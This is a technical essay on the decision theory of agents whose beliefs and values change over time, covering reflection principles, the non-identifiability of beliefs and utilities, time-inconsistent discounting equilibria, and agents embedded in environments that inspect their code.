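A later self can lose confidence while its memories remain intact. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. Suppose you are on the mountain path and certain of your route. When you arrive, you'll remember the mountains correctly, but your credence that you came that way will fall to one half, because you would have the same memories if you had gone by sea.

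van Fraassen (1995) compared most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that his judgement would fail when he heard the sirens. He defended a generalised version of the principle without relying on Dutch books.

### Briggs's repair

Briggs limits the reflection principle to agents that are certain they will condition on their evidence and that this evidence will be true. The agents must also know what they believe and be able to list in advance everything they might learn. Briggs shows that reflection then follows from the ordinary rules of probability. If the evaluator learns that its successor's credence in rain will be 0.2, it can infer that the successor will see some evidence that would lead the evaluator to 0.2 as well. Several pieces of evidence might do this, but the evaluator's credence is then an average of probabilities that are all 0.2, so it is also 0.2.

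LSQ breaks one of these conditions, though which one depends on how the drug works. If it makes you more confident than your evidence warrants, you won't be conditioning. If it makes you hallucinate God announcing that you can fly, you may condition perfectly, but on false evidence. In the spaghetti example, you won't be conditioning on everything you have observed.

Few agents can be certain of their future reasoning, so Briggs adds a formula for the rest:

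ρ(A | ρ′(A) = r) = r − D_r

D_r is how much the evaluator expects the successor's credence in A, r, to exceed the probability the evaluator would give A if it knew both r and the successor's evidence. In an example from Patrick Maher, you are 90 per cent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed. If he doesn't know, he'll guess. Either way, he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says "heads", the chance that he is right is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. Since r is 1, D_r is 0.05, and learning now that you will be certain of heads should raise your current credence in heads only to 0.95.

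The formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so it can't determine how far an agent should trust its successor. But it can combine the two umbrella cases. Suppose the successor will read the forecast, but with probability q = 0.1 a fault will set its credence to 0.2 whatever the forecast says. The successor then ends up at 0.2 with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The probability that it ends up there and it rains is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.116. If the evaluator learns only that its successor's credence is 0.2, its own credence in rain should be 0.116 / 0.28, or about 0.41.

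This is just above 0.4, so the evaluator would still prefer the umbrella. It values leaving the choice to its successor at 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6.4 = 5.96, slightly less than the 6 it would get by fixing the choice now. The two options have equal value when q = 1/11, about 9 per cent. Even an agent that usually learns well may therefore have reason to bind its successor, if the successor's mistakes would reduce utility enough.

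Briggs also explains why the Dutch book doesn't show that the evaluator is to blame. Today's two bets don't guarantee a loss by themselves. The agent gains 20p on the ticket and 30p on the even bet if the fault occurs, it rains, and the successor keeps the ticket. The agent is certain to lose only because the successor will sell the ticket after the fault has changed its beliefs.

For Briggs, this reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence. The agent would be incoherent only if the bets lost even in possible worlds where it had different beliefs. An agent with self-doubt suspects that its beliefs are or will be incoherent, and it may be right. But an agent that actually fails to condition on its evidence is incoherent by the same test, provided that it can't mistake what it has learned.

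Christensen had gone further, arguing that a person's beliefs at different times need not fit together any better than the beliefs of two different people. Briggs objects that this would make inference and planning impossible, because the earlier and later beliefs of someone who reasons properly fit together better than those of two strangers. On Briggs's view, the evaluator can require its successor to condition, but it doesn't have to pretend that the successor will.

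Some cases are harder to classify. Briggs imagines an agnostic deciding whether to study at William James University, where the professors think people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects to become a theist there. If the university corrupts its students' standards of evidence, this expectation is no reason to become a theist now. If it teaches them to notice a kind of evidence they had been missing, the agnostic should give some weight to their own future theism. But Briggs's account cannot accommodate an education that gives students good reason to question conditioning itself.

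A similar problem would arise for an agent that plans to replace its belief ρ with a better one. The new belief isn't ρ conditioned on evidence, so by the test used here the recursion needs a second belief. The agent will use ρ to judge the replacement. A limited reasoner may still have good grounds to trust a successor that has simply thought for longer, but that trust needs a separate theory.

### One pattern of choices, two descriptions

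All of this assumes that we can tell which part of an agent is its belief and which part is its utility function. The evaluator in the umbrella example had a credence of 0.8 in rain. But another description, with a credence of 0.2, fits all its choices equally well. It multiplies every payoff in the rain by 4 and every payoff on a dry day by 1/4:

| Description | Credence in rain | Umbrella: rain, dry | Going without: rain, dry | Value of umbrella | Value of going without |
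|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 6, 6 | 0, 10 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 24, 1.5 | 0, 2.5 | 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 6 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 |

The values match because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility. B gives rain a quarter of the probability that A does, but its utilities in the rain are four times as large. On a dry day, it's the other way round. The values would also match for boots, sunglasses or anything else the agent could choose. A fits someone who expects rain, while B fits someone who thinks rain unlikely but cares far more about what happens on rainy days, perhaps because they will have to walk home in a suit. Utility of this kind is state-dependent, meaning the same outcome can have a different utility in different states of the world.

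Watching the agent learn doesn't distinguish the descriptions either. When the forecast is "dry", the credence in rain falls from 0.8 to 0.2 under A, and from 0.2 to about 0.015 under B. The agent then goes without the umbrella under both descriptions.

This matters when one self supplies the belief and another supplies the utility. Suppose the evaluator follows the rule "my utility, your beliefs", keeping its own utility function but adopting its successor's credence in rain, which is 0.2. Under description A, the umbrella is then worth 6 and going without is worth 8, so the evaluator should go without. Under description B, the evaluator's own credence is already 0.2, so the umbrella is still worth 6 and going without is still worth 2, and the evaluator should take the umbrella.

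This problem affects the value functions that defer on belief alone or on utility alone. The two-pair recursion avoids it because it never combines one self's belief with another self's utility function. It multiplies ρ by u to value outcomes and ρ′ by u′ to predict what the successor will do, and both products stay the same if the description changes. This still holds in longer games if each history's utility falls by the same factor as its probability rises.

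Describing both selves in the same way would also solve the problem. Description B divides the evaluator's odds of rain by 16. Doing the same to the successor's odds turns its credence of 0.2 into 0.015. With B's payoffs, the umbrella is then worth about 1.85 and going without about 2.46, so the recommendation is again to go without. But neither self's choices show which descriptions match, just as an ordinary utility function doesn't show how one self's units compare with another's.

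The forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition as an example of a proposal that depends on separating beliefs from values. Under this proposal, an AI system would work out what people want by correcting their false beliefs while treating their values with much more respect. If people's choices fit several combinations of beliefs and values, the system has to identify the right one before it can correct anything.

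### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

In the theory developed by Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, an agent ranks events of every kind, including its own acts and the weather. In *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker (1998) states the main condition on these rankings. If you prefer A to B and they can't both happen, then "A or B" must rank between them. For example, if you would rather picnic in Alder Park than in Buckeye Park, news that the picnic will be in one of the two should please you less than news that it will be in Alder Park.

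*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that this framework lets you calculate an agent's credences from its utilities:

ρ(A) = (V(A or not A) − V(not A)) / (V(A) − V(not A))

V(A) is the expected utility if A is true, and V(A or not A) is the expected utility overall. Take an agent that is certain to go without an umbrella. Under one description of the agent, V(rain) is 0, V(no rain) is 10 and V(rain or no rain) is 2, so its credence in rain is (2 − 10) / (0 − 10) = 0.8. Under another, V(no rain) is 2.5 and the other two values are the same, so its credence in rain is (2 − 2.5) / (0 − 2.5) = 0.2. The formula recovers the credence exactly, but only from numerical utilities, and more than one set of numbers fits the same choices.

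The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation describes how these numbers can vary while the whole ranking stays the same. Let P(E) be the probability of an event and let Q(E) = P(E) × V(E), so that V = Q / P (Q is not a Q-value here). Then define:

P′ = aP + bQ

Q′ = cP + dQ

The constants must satisfy ad − bc > 0 and keep P′ positive for every event that could happen. The new expected utility is V′ = (c + dV) / (a + bV), which rises whenever V rises, so every event keeps its place in the ranking. If b = 0, the transformation is the familiar change of utility's unit and zero point. Otherwise, it multiplies the probability of each possible world by a + bu, where u is the world's utility. The umbrella example made the same kind of trade with a factor that depended on the weather, but it kept only the ranking of the acts, while this transformation also keeps the ranking of events such as rain.

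In *probability is real and value is complex*, Demski draws each event as an arrow, with P on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis. The slope of the arrow is the event's expected utility. He credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, who built on an observation by Vladimir Nesov. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes the probabilities and utilities but does not change the ranking of events, as long as no arrow rotates past the vertical.

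In his example, you can take a left or a right path. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. The two worlds are equally likely, and you are equally likely to take either path. Turning the arrows by 30 degrees gives:

| Path | Chance of Left World, before | Expected utility, before | Chance of Left World, after | Expected utility, after |
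|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Right | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The left path is better in both versions, but after the rotation your choice of path is evidence about which world you are in. One commenter objected that this makes little sense, since it requires probabilities for your own actions and an unexplained link between those actions and hidden facts. Demski agreed that the link was strange and said he hadn't expected it before working out the example, but he still thought it followed from the theory. Other axioms, such as L. J. Savage's, rule out the rotation, but he regarded that as cheating.

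Demski concludes that probability and utility may be meaningless in isolation, and that a probability might express how much the agent cares about what happens in a particular world. Another commenter compares this to finance, where traders price options with "risk-neutral" probabilities. An investor who dreads a crash may pay the same for insurance as one who is indifferent to risk but thinks a crash is more likely.

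The range of utilities determines how much freedom the transformation leaves. If an agent's utilities are unbounded above and below, a + bu stays positive everywhere only if b = 0, so the probabilities are unique. But Everitt and colleagues limit utility to the range from 0 to 1, where a small enough nonzero b always works. In their notation, even a complete ranking of events is therefore compatible with more than one set of beliefs.

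Averaging beliefs and utilities separately can also cause trouble when several selves try to compromise. Suppose one self has a credence of 0.8 in rain and values going without an umbrella at 28 if it's dry and 0 if it's wet. Another has a credence of 0.2 in rain and values going without at 10 if it's dry and −12 if it's wet. Both value taking the umbrella at 6, and going without has an expected utility of 5.6 for each, so both would take it. But if they average their credences and utilities separately, their joint credence in rain is 0.5, and going without is worth 19 if it's dry and −6 if it's wet. Its expected utility is then 6.5, so they would leave the umbrella at home even though both prefer to take it. In a comment on his post, Demski suggests averaging the arrows instead, which keeps each self's beliefs together with its utilities, though he hadn't worked this out in detail.

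### Evidence other than choice

Several writers accept that choices can't determine the split and look for other evidence. Joyce (1999) proves a theorem like Bolker's but starts from judgements about which events are more probable as well as judgements about which are preferable. An agent that judges rain more likely than a dry day can't have a credence of 0.2 in rain, whatever it chooses to do about umbrellas. A commenter on Demski's post similarly favoured the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from consistency conditions on beliefs before bringing in utility.

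Ease of communication is another reason to prefer one way of separating beliefs from values. A follow-up comment on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* tentatively suggests that evolution favoured people who shared starting beliefs and differed mainly in what they wanted. If you and a friend would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, your friend can tell you that the chance of rain is 0.8 without passing on every observation behind it. An evaluator and its successor could also compare beliefs this way, provided they started from the same ones.

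You could also separate the agent's beliefs from its utilities by looking inside it. If its designers stored its model for predicting percepts in one place and its utility function in another, they can read each one directly. They can also check the model against the weather. If it rains on about 80 of every 100 days when the agent is in this state, the record fits a credence of 0.8, not 0.2.

This works only if the agent has separate beliefs and values to inspect. Two commenters on the same post disagreed about a dog that someone pokes with a hot poker whenever it barks. One argued that the dog's values stay the same and it learns that barking leads to pain. The other thought it more likely that the connections that trigger barking just weaken, and that this change could equally be a new belief or a new value.

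## Many future selves, each anticipating the next

In the letter game and the umbrella example, the present self has to predict only one successor that differs from it. If an agent changes at every step, each self has to predict a successor that is also predicting the next one. Economists have studied such chains mainly through discounting, where the selves disagree only about how much weight to give each date.

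*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a familiar example. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would take $100 at once over $110 the next day. Someone who halves every amount they can't have today would choose this way. A month ahead, they value the $110 at $55 and the $100 at $50, but when the day comes the $100 keeps its full value, while the $110 is still worth $55 to them.

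This is a case of time inconsistency. The weights are part of how each self scores a history, so each date has its own utility function. The successor map T replaces u at every step, whatever the agent does, and leaves ρ unchanged.

### When a plan survives

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who spreads consumption of a fixed stock over several years and may revise the plan at any time. He separated two reasons for giving a date extra weight. You might care about drinking champagne on 26 September because it's your birthday, or because it's soon. The birthday matters just as much in January as in August, so it causes no conflict between selves. But the extra weight a date gets for being soon grows as the date approaches.

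Let λ(s) be the weight on utility that is s years away. In 1956, a person weighs 1957 against 1958 in the ratio λ(1) to λ(2). A year later, they weigh the same two years in the ratio λ(0) to λ(1). They are certain to keep their old plan only if the ratio for any two years stays the same as time passes, which requires λ(s) = k^s for some constant k. The discount factor γ used so far has this form, so it never gives a later self a reason to change an earlier self's plan.

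Strotz thought a person with any other λ who foresees the conflict has two options. They can precommit, which means removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. Or they can use consistent planning, which means picking the best plan among those they will actually follow. Strotz thought people precommit less often than one might expect because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and want to keep their options open.

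### Missing one of four films

In their 1999 study of procrastination, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, compared people who foresee such conflicts with people who don't. They used a simple form of discounting in which the self at time t maximises:

u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …)

Here u_t is the utility at time t, δ is an ordinary discount factor and β sets the bias towards the present. The person is time-consistent if β is 1, but each self gives its own date extra weight if β is below 1.

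In their main example, you must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The report brings the same later reward whenever you write it, so only the missed film matters. Let δ = 1 and β = 1/2, so each self halves every later cost.

A time-consistent planner doesn't halve anything. They miss the film worth 3 and write the report in the first week.

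A naive planner halves later costs but expects to keep to today's plan. In the first week, they compare a cost of 3 now with 5/2 = 2.5 next week, and wait. They compare 5 with 8/2 = 4 in the second week and 8 with 13/2 = 6.5 in the third, and wait both times. They write the report in the fourth week and miss the best film.

A sophisticated planner has the same preferences but predicts each later choice correctly, starting from the end:

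- In week 4, the report is due, so the planner has to write it.
- In week 3, writing costs 8 and waiting costs 13/2 = 6.5, so that self will wait.
- In week 2, writing costs 5. Waiting means writing in week 4, because the next self will also wait, and costs 6.5. This self will write the report.
- In week 1, writing costs 3. Waiting means writing in week 2, which costs 2.5, so the first self waits.

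The sophisticated planner therefore misses the film worth 5.

| Week | Cost of writing now | Expected cost of waiting, naive | Expected cost of waiting, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In the first week, both planners assign the same Q-values and predict that they will write the report next Saturday. Only the sophisticated planner has a good reason for this prediction. The naive planner uses the value function that ignores the change, while the sophisticated planner applies the two-pair recursion to a chain of four selves.

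### When foresight makes things worse

Now suppose you have a coupon for only one of the four films. Seeing a film brings utility at once, so β makes each self too eager instead of too reluctant. The time-consistent planner waits for the film worth 13. The naive planner also intends to wait, but in the third week prefers 8 now to 13/2 = 6.5 later, so sees the film worth 8.

The sophisticated planner foresees this weakness and expects the third-week self to take the film worth 8. For the second-week self, waiting is therefore worth only 8/2 = 4, so that self would take the film worth 5. For the first-week self, waiting is then worth 5/2 = 2.5, so that self takes the film worth 3.

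This outcome is worse than the naive planner's even by the standard of the first self, who values the film worth 8 at 4. The first self was right to expect that its successor would use the coupon in the second week. A naive successor would have waited, because it would have mistakenly believed that it could hold out until the last week. The first self can therefore be worse off when every self predicts correctly than when every self makes the naive mistake.

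The sophisticated planner would pay for a binding promise to see the last film, because it is worth 13/2 = 6.5 to the first self, 3.5 more than that self gets otherwise. The naive planner would pay nothing for the promise, because they expect to see that film anyway.

Foresight can also make a person act earlier than even a time-consistent planner would. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, you must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and miss televised sport worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. The paper brings a later reward of 12 if you write it on Friday and 18 otherwise. The time-consistent planner writes on Saturday, for a net 18 − 8 = 10. The sophisticated planner, who halves the value of anything later, would put the paper off on Saturday, because writing then would be worth 9 − 8 = 1 and waiting until Sunday 9 − 6.5 = 2.5. On Friday, the choice is therefore between writing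 now, worth 6 − 3 = 3, and writing on Sunday, worth 2.5, so the sophisticated planner writes on Friday.

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge each planner's results from an imaginary earlier date, when all the costs and rewards still lie in the future and so no week gets extra weight. By this measure, even a β close to 1 can lead to large losses over a long chain. Only naive planners can lose this heavily when the costs are immediate, because they delay repeatedly, and only sophisticated planners can lose this heavily when the rewards are immediate, as with the coupon.

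This means the evaluating pair belongs to none of the selves that act. Strotz had suggested something similar. He would trust the Mr Smith of the 1950s to divide his spending between 1960 and 1970, provided that neither date was close. But he also described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and doubted that one could say which of them should be sovereign.

### Discount weights that depend on age

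Strotz's result assumes that every self uses the same weights for the same distances. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption. They let d^k_t be the weight that the self at time k puts on a reward at time t, and prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when:

d^k_t = α_k d^1_t for all t ≥ k

Each later self must use the first self's weights multiplied by some constant α_k, which doesn't affect its ranking of plans. If two selves weighed some pair of dates in different ratios, they would disagree in an environment that offered a choice between suitably sized rewards on the two dates.

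The weights can have almost any pattern. An agent that cares equally about every step up to a fixed date, and about nothing afterwards, is time-consistent, but one that always looks the same number of steps ahead is not, as the commenter on Heinisch's post noticed about AIXI.

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly such an agent can do. At each step, it can collect a single reward or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent counts only the present step and the next one, so it always prefers the slightly larger reward one step ahead. If it's naive, it waits forever and gets nothing. Small inconsistencies do less damage, because the first self's loss from later changes of plan has a bound that depends on how much the selves' weights differ. Rounding errors in a discount factor therefore can't cause such a large loss.

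Lattimore and Hutter treat the selves of an agent that knows it is inconsistent as players in a game, one for each time step. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, the self in charge can't do better under its own weights by changing only its own action. The sophisticated planner's strategy in the film example meets this condition.

Another of their examples shows how this differs from ordinary planning with unusual discount weights. The first self weighs rewards at three successive steps by 2, 1 and 2, and the second self weighs the last two steps by 3 and 1. The first self can take a reward of 4 at once, which it values at 8. Otherwise it gets 1 and leaves the second self to choose between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. Including the initial 1, the first self values these two paths at 5 and 9. The second self values what remains at 9 and 6, so it would take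 the 3. The first self therefore takes the 4, although it would prefer to wait if the second self would choose 1 followed by 3.

If the tempting 3 is reduced to 1, the second self prefers to wait, because it values waiting at 6 and the other path at 3. The first self now leaves the choice to the second and gets 9. Making one path worse has made the first self give up the 4. An agent with a single set of weights would never do this, because if it preferred the 4 to both paths before, it would still prefer the 4 after one of them became worse.

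### Keeping the evaluating date as an index

The Bellman equation defines Q* recursively by passing a single number back from each situation to the one before it. This works when all the selves agree on that number. *A theory of Markovian time-inconsistent stochastic control in discrete time* (Bjork and Murgoci, 2014) replaces the equation with a system of equations for selves that disagree.

The system has auxiliary functions as well as the value function V. Some versions, such as the one in *Equilibrium control theory for Kihlstrom-Mirman preferences in continuous time* (2024), give an auxiliary function the evaluating date as a separate argument. For rewards that add up over time, and a game with a last step, the idea comes to this:

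f_m(n, x) = r_m(n, x, a) + E[f_m(n + 1, x′)], where a = π(n, x)

π(n, x) = argmax_a (r_n(n, x, a) + E[f_n(n + 1, x′)])

V(n, x) = f_n(n, x)

Here x is the state at date n, x′ is the next state, and r_m is the reward as the self at date m weighs it. f_m(n, x) is the value, to the self at date m, of being in state x at date n when all the selves from date n on follow π. The first equation keeps m fixed while n moves forward. In the second, each self chooses by its own weights.

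The film example needs only a small table. Each column belongs to one evaluating self, and the entries are costs:

| Report unwritten at the start of | What the selves then do | Week-1 self | Week-2 self | Week-3 self | Week-4 self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | Write | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Week 3 | Wait, then write in week 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | – |
| Week 2 | Write | 2.5 | 5 | – | – |
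| Week 1 | Wait, then write in week 2 | 2.5 | – | – | – |

V is the last number in each row, the cost to the self in charge at that time. If the first self used V to evaluate waiting, it would compare 3 now with 5 and write the report at once. It should instead compare 3 with 2.5, the number in its own column.

Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, include the correction in the equation for V. They take the next self's value, subtract that self's evaluation of the future and add the present self's. In the first week, this gives 5 − 5 + 2.5 = 2.5. Their extra index is the evaluating self's state instead of its date, which suits an investor whose attitude to risk depends on current wealth.

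The index m plays the same role as the subscript κ in W_κ(h, κ′). The system doesn't need a second argument for the acting pair, because the date and state already determine who acts. They wouldn't determine this for the smoker who may or may not have taken the drug, unless the state recorded whether the smoker had taken it. All the selves in this model use the same probabilities for the next state. To represent changes of belief as well, E would need the subscript m, just as it has the subscript ρ in the two-pair recursion.

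In another respect, Björk and colleagues' system covers more than the two-pair recursion, because it lets the present self care about a nonlinear function of an expected value, which no average of utilities over outcomes can represent. Suppose an investor scores a plan by its mean minus its variance. A fair coin will leave them with 2 on heads and 0 on tails, and after heads they may throw away 1. Keeping everything has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, for a score of 0. Throwing away 1 after heads has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.25. Before the toss, the investor therefore wants to throw away 1 after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, the variance is zero either way, so the later self keeps the 2. The system handles such cases with a further auxiliary function that tracks the expected final state.

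In continuous time, each self acts only for an instant, so changing one self's action doesn't affect the outcome. Björk and colleagues therefore let a self deviate for a short interval, divide its gain by the length of the interval, and let the length shrink to zero. They assume that the present state contains everything that matters about the past. *Me, myself and I* (Hernández and Possamaï, 2020) derives an infinite family of equations for problems where the whole history matters, and proves that the equilibria and their values can be characterised if and only if this family is well-posed.

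### Chains with no last self

If the game never ends, there is no last self from which to work backwards.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a subgame-perfect policy exists in an endless game if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected value of the far future shrinks to zero. They set all rewards after some step N to zero and solve that game backwards. They then let N grow and choose a sequence of solutions that agree on longer and longer histories. The limit of this sequence is an equilibrium of the endless game.

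There may be more than one equilibrium. Take the agent that looks two steps ahead and can collect 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If the next self will collect, the present self prefers to wait for the larger reward. If the next self will wait, the present self collects at once, because waiting would bring it nothing within its two steps. The selves must therefore alternate. In one equilibrium, the selves at odd steps would collect, so the first self takes 1/2. In the other, the selves at even steps would collect, so the first self waits and the second takes 2/3.

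The first self's Q-value for waiting is 0 in the first equilibrium and 2/3 in the second, even though its belief and every self's utility function are the same in both.

Looking at long games that do end doesn't settle which of the two equilibria to choose. If the game ends at step N, the last self will collect, the one before it will wait, and so on back to the start. The first self therefore collects if N is odd and waits if N is even. Its choice keeps switching as N grows, so each equilibrium is a limit of finite games. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the equilibrium it prefers, since it moves first. They add that this problem has received surprisingly little study, and take it as another reason to build agents with time-consistent discounting.

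The choice can be much wider than two. Krusell and Smith (1999), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, studied a consumer who lives forever, knows everything about the future except how to control it, and discounts with β and δ. In each period, the consumer solves the first of these equations:

max_k′ [u(f(k) − k′) + βδV(k′)]

V(k) = u(f(k) − g(k)) + δV(g(k))

Here k is present wealth, k′ is the amount saved, f(k) is what the wealth produces, and u is the utility of spending the rest. The consumer expects every later self to follow the rule g. The second equation gives the value of what those selves will do, so it contains no maximum. It contains no β because the present self weighs later periods against each other by δ alone. The rule g is an equilibrium if it also solves the first equation at every level of wealth.

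Krusell and Smith construct a continuum of such rules, in which savings rise in steps as wealth grows. Suppose the present self is expected to leave its successor just enough wealth to reach a step. If it leaves a little more, the successor will spend the extra, and the present self doesn't value that spending enough to give up its own. If it leaves a little less, the successor will save a whole step less. The steps persist only because the selves disagree about this drop. The successor is almost indifferent to it, but the present self cares more about the periods that follow, so it avoids the drop.

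By this method, wealth can settle at any level where the gross return on savings lies between 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ). With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.95, the range of net returns is about 6 to 17 per cent. With β = 1, it shrinks to a single return of about 5 per cent. Two consumers with the same wealth and preferences can thus save different amounts without either making a mistake.

*Multiple solutions under quasi-exponential discounting* (2009) shows that equilibria with different payoffs occur throughout an open set of decision problems, even with few states and actions. Because the set is open, a small enough change to the payoffs of one of these problems won't remove the extra equilibria.

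A Q-value for an endless chain therefore needs one more label and becomes Q_κ^Π, where Π is the policy that all the selves expect one another to follow. Björk and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, the notation for their value function should include this equilibrium policy as well as the date and the state. Knowing every self's belief-utility pair isn't always enough to work out Π.

### Computing an equilibrium

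Most algorithms look for a policy that depends only on the present state, because a policy on full histories is too large to store. With this restriction, there may be no equilibrium in which every self picks a definite action.

Suppose a chore costs 6 on the day you do it and brings 20 the next day, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Doing it today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 3. Doing it tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (0.9 × (−6) + 0.81 × 20) = 5.4, and each further day of delay multiplies this by 0.9. Every day looks the same until you do the chore, so a deterministic rule must be either "always do it" or "never do it". Neither is an equilibrium, because today's self prefers to wait if tomorrow's self will do it, and prefers to do it now if no later self will.

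Randomising solves the problem. If each later self does the chore with probability 1/9, waiting is worth (5.4 × 1/9) / (1 − 0.9 × 8/9) = 0.6/0.2 = 3, the same as doing it today. Today's self is then indifferent, so using the same probability is optimal for it too. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem still holds, because it allows policies that depend on the date. One such policy, doing the chore only every seventh day, is also an equilibrium, and it can start on any of the first seven days.

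A natural way to search for an equilibrium is policy iteration. You guess a policy, compute each self's Q-values assuming later selves will follow it, switch every self to its best action, and repeat. In the chore example, the policy "always" leads every self to wait and "never" leads every self to act, so the search alternates between the two without reaching an equilibrium.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, soften these switches by adding a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, scaled by a number λ. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the present state contains everything relevant about the past.) Each self then gives every action some probability, with better actions more likely, so a small change in Q-values no longer makes it switch completely. The reward in their model can depend on the date and state from which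 it is evaluated, so the model covers many kinds of disagreement besides discounting.

They prove that an equilibrium exists with the bonus, and that as λ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches one for the original problem. If the selves discount the future strongly enough, policy iteration converges exponentially fast, and the equilibrium with the bonus is unique within the class of value functions they consider. The Q-values are then unique too. With weak discounting, policy iteration can fail. Cao and Wang give an example with two states and a unique equilibrium where it ends up alternating between two other policies.

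The bonus distorts what the selves want. A smaller λ reduces the distortion, but the convergence guarantee then requires stronger discounting. The error bound adds the two effects, so one can estimate how much any self could still gain by deviating after a given number of rounds.

Reinforcement learning has made less progress on such equilibria. According to Cao and Wang, earlier algorithms for hyperbolic and other non-exponential discounting mostly compute the plan that the first self wants to impose on the others. A sophisticated agent can't use that plan unless it can precommit. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning equilibria in continuous time as very limited, and develops a method for policies that don't randomise, because random policies bring additional difficulties. *A non-zero-sum game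 with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (2025) applies learning to two competing investors who each face this problem. Whether the equilibrium policy is unique is still an open question in that setting, so the method aims at one particular equilibrium.

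## Environments that respond to the agent's makeup

So far, each self in the chain has affected the environment only through its actions. This assumption, called modification independence, often fails. An employer tries to judge an applicant's honesty before there is anything to steal, and the people dealing with an AI system may have read its code. In such cases, the agent's percepts depend on what it is as well as on what it does. Everitt and colleagues assumed modification independence mainly for technical reasons, and thought it reasonable as long as something protects the agent's internals.

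### The term that fails

Suppose the chess agent plays on a server that inspects each player's program. The server gives an average reward of 0.8 a step to programs with a certified utility function and 0.6 to the rest, even if they make the same moves. The agent could install a certified function u′ that leads to the same moves it makes now. Under its present utility function, which just counts reward, making no change is worth 6. If the higher rewards start on the next step, installing u′ is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8.

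The two-pair recursion can't produce the 7.8. It takes the probability of each percept from ρ(e | ha), and if both programs have made the same moves and seen the same percepts, this term is the same for both. It needs another argument:

W_κ(h, κ′) = Σ_e ρ(e | h, a, κ′) [u(hae) + γW_κ(hae, κ″)]

The only change is that κ′, the pair now in charge, affects the percepts directly as well as choosing a.

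A belief-utility pair may not describe the agent in enough detail. If the server responds only to the agent's aims, κ′ is enough. An opponent who simulates the agent responds to its whole policy, so the extra argument has to be π′. A virus that attacks one kind of processor responds to the hardware, which π′ does not determine, because two machines can run the same policy on different processors.

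The theorem about realistic agents no longer holds either, because behaviour in situations that never occur can now affect utility. Under the theorem, the chess agent could install a successor that would resign after an opening it never plays. But an opponent who has read the program may play differently because the successor would resign there.

### When the environment computes the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) removed the separation between agent and environment in two stages. In the first, the environment can overwrite the agent's code and memory. At each step the agent proposes a successor, and the environment returns the actual one, which may differ. A separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the code. Such an agent can predict that people will upgrade its sensors or its program, which AIXI can't do even in principle.

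Already at this stage, no reward-seeking agent does as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

In the second stage, the environment also runs the code. Actions and percepts disappear from the formula, and each step simply produces the next version of the agent:

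V(π_{<t}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) [γ_t u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})]

Here π_t is the agent's program and memory at step t, π_{<t} is the sequence of earlier versions, and π_{1:t} is that sequence with π_t added. The weights γ_t determine how much each step counts and add up to 1.

The formula has no maximum because ρ now predicts the agent's later choices. The only maximum is over the first program, π_1, whose length in bits is limited. Orseau and Ring interpret the limit as the length of the longest program the programmers are willing to write. Later versions can be longer if the environment makes them so.

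The belief ρ and the utility function u therefore belong to whoever picks the first program. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define this program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice, though they add that the programmers are also part of the environment. The evaluating pair from the two-pair recursion remains and never changes. ρ absorbs the acting pair and the successor map T, and gives the probability of each next program directly.

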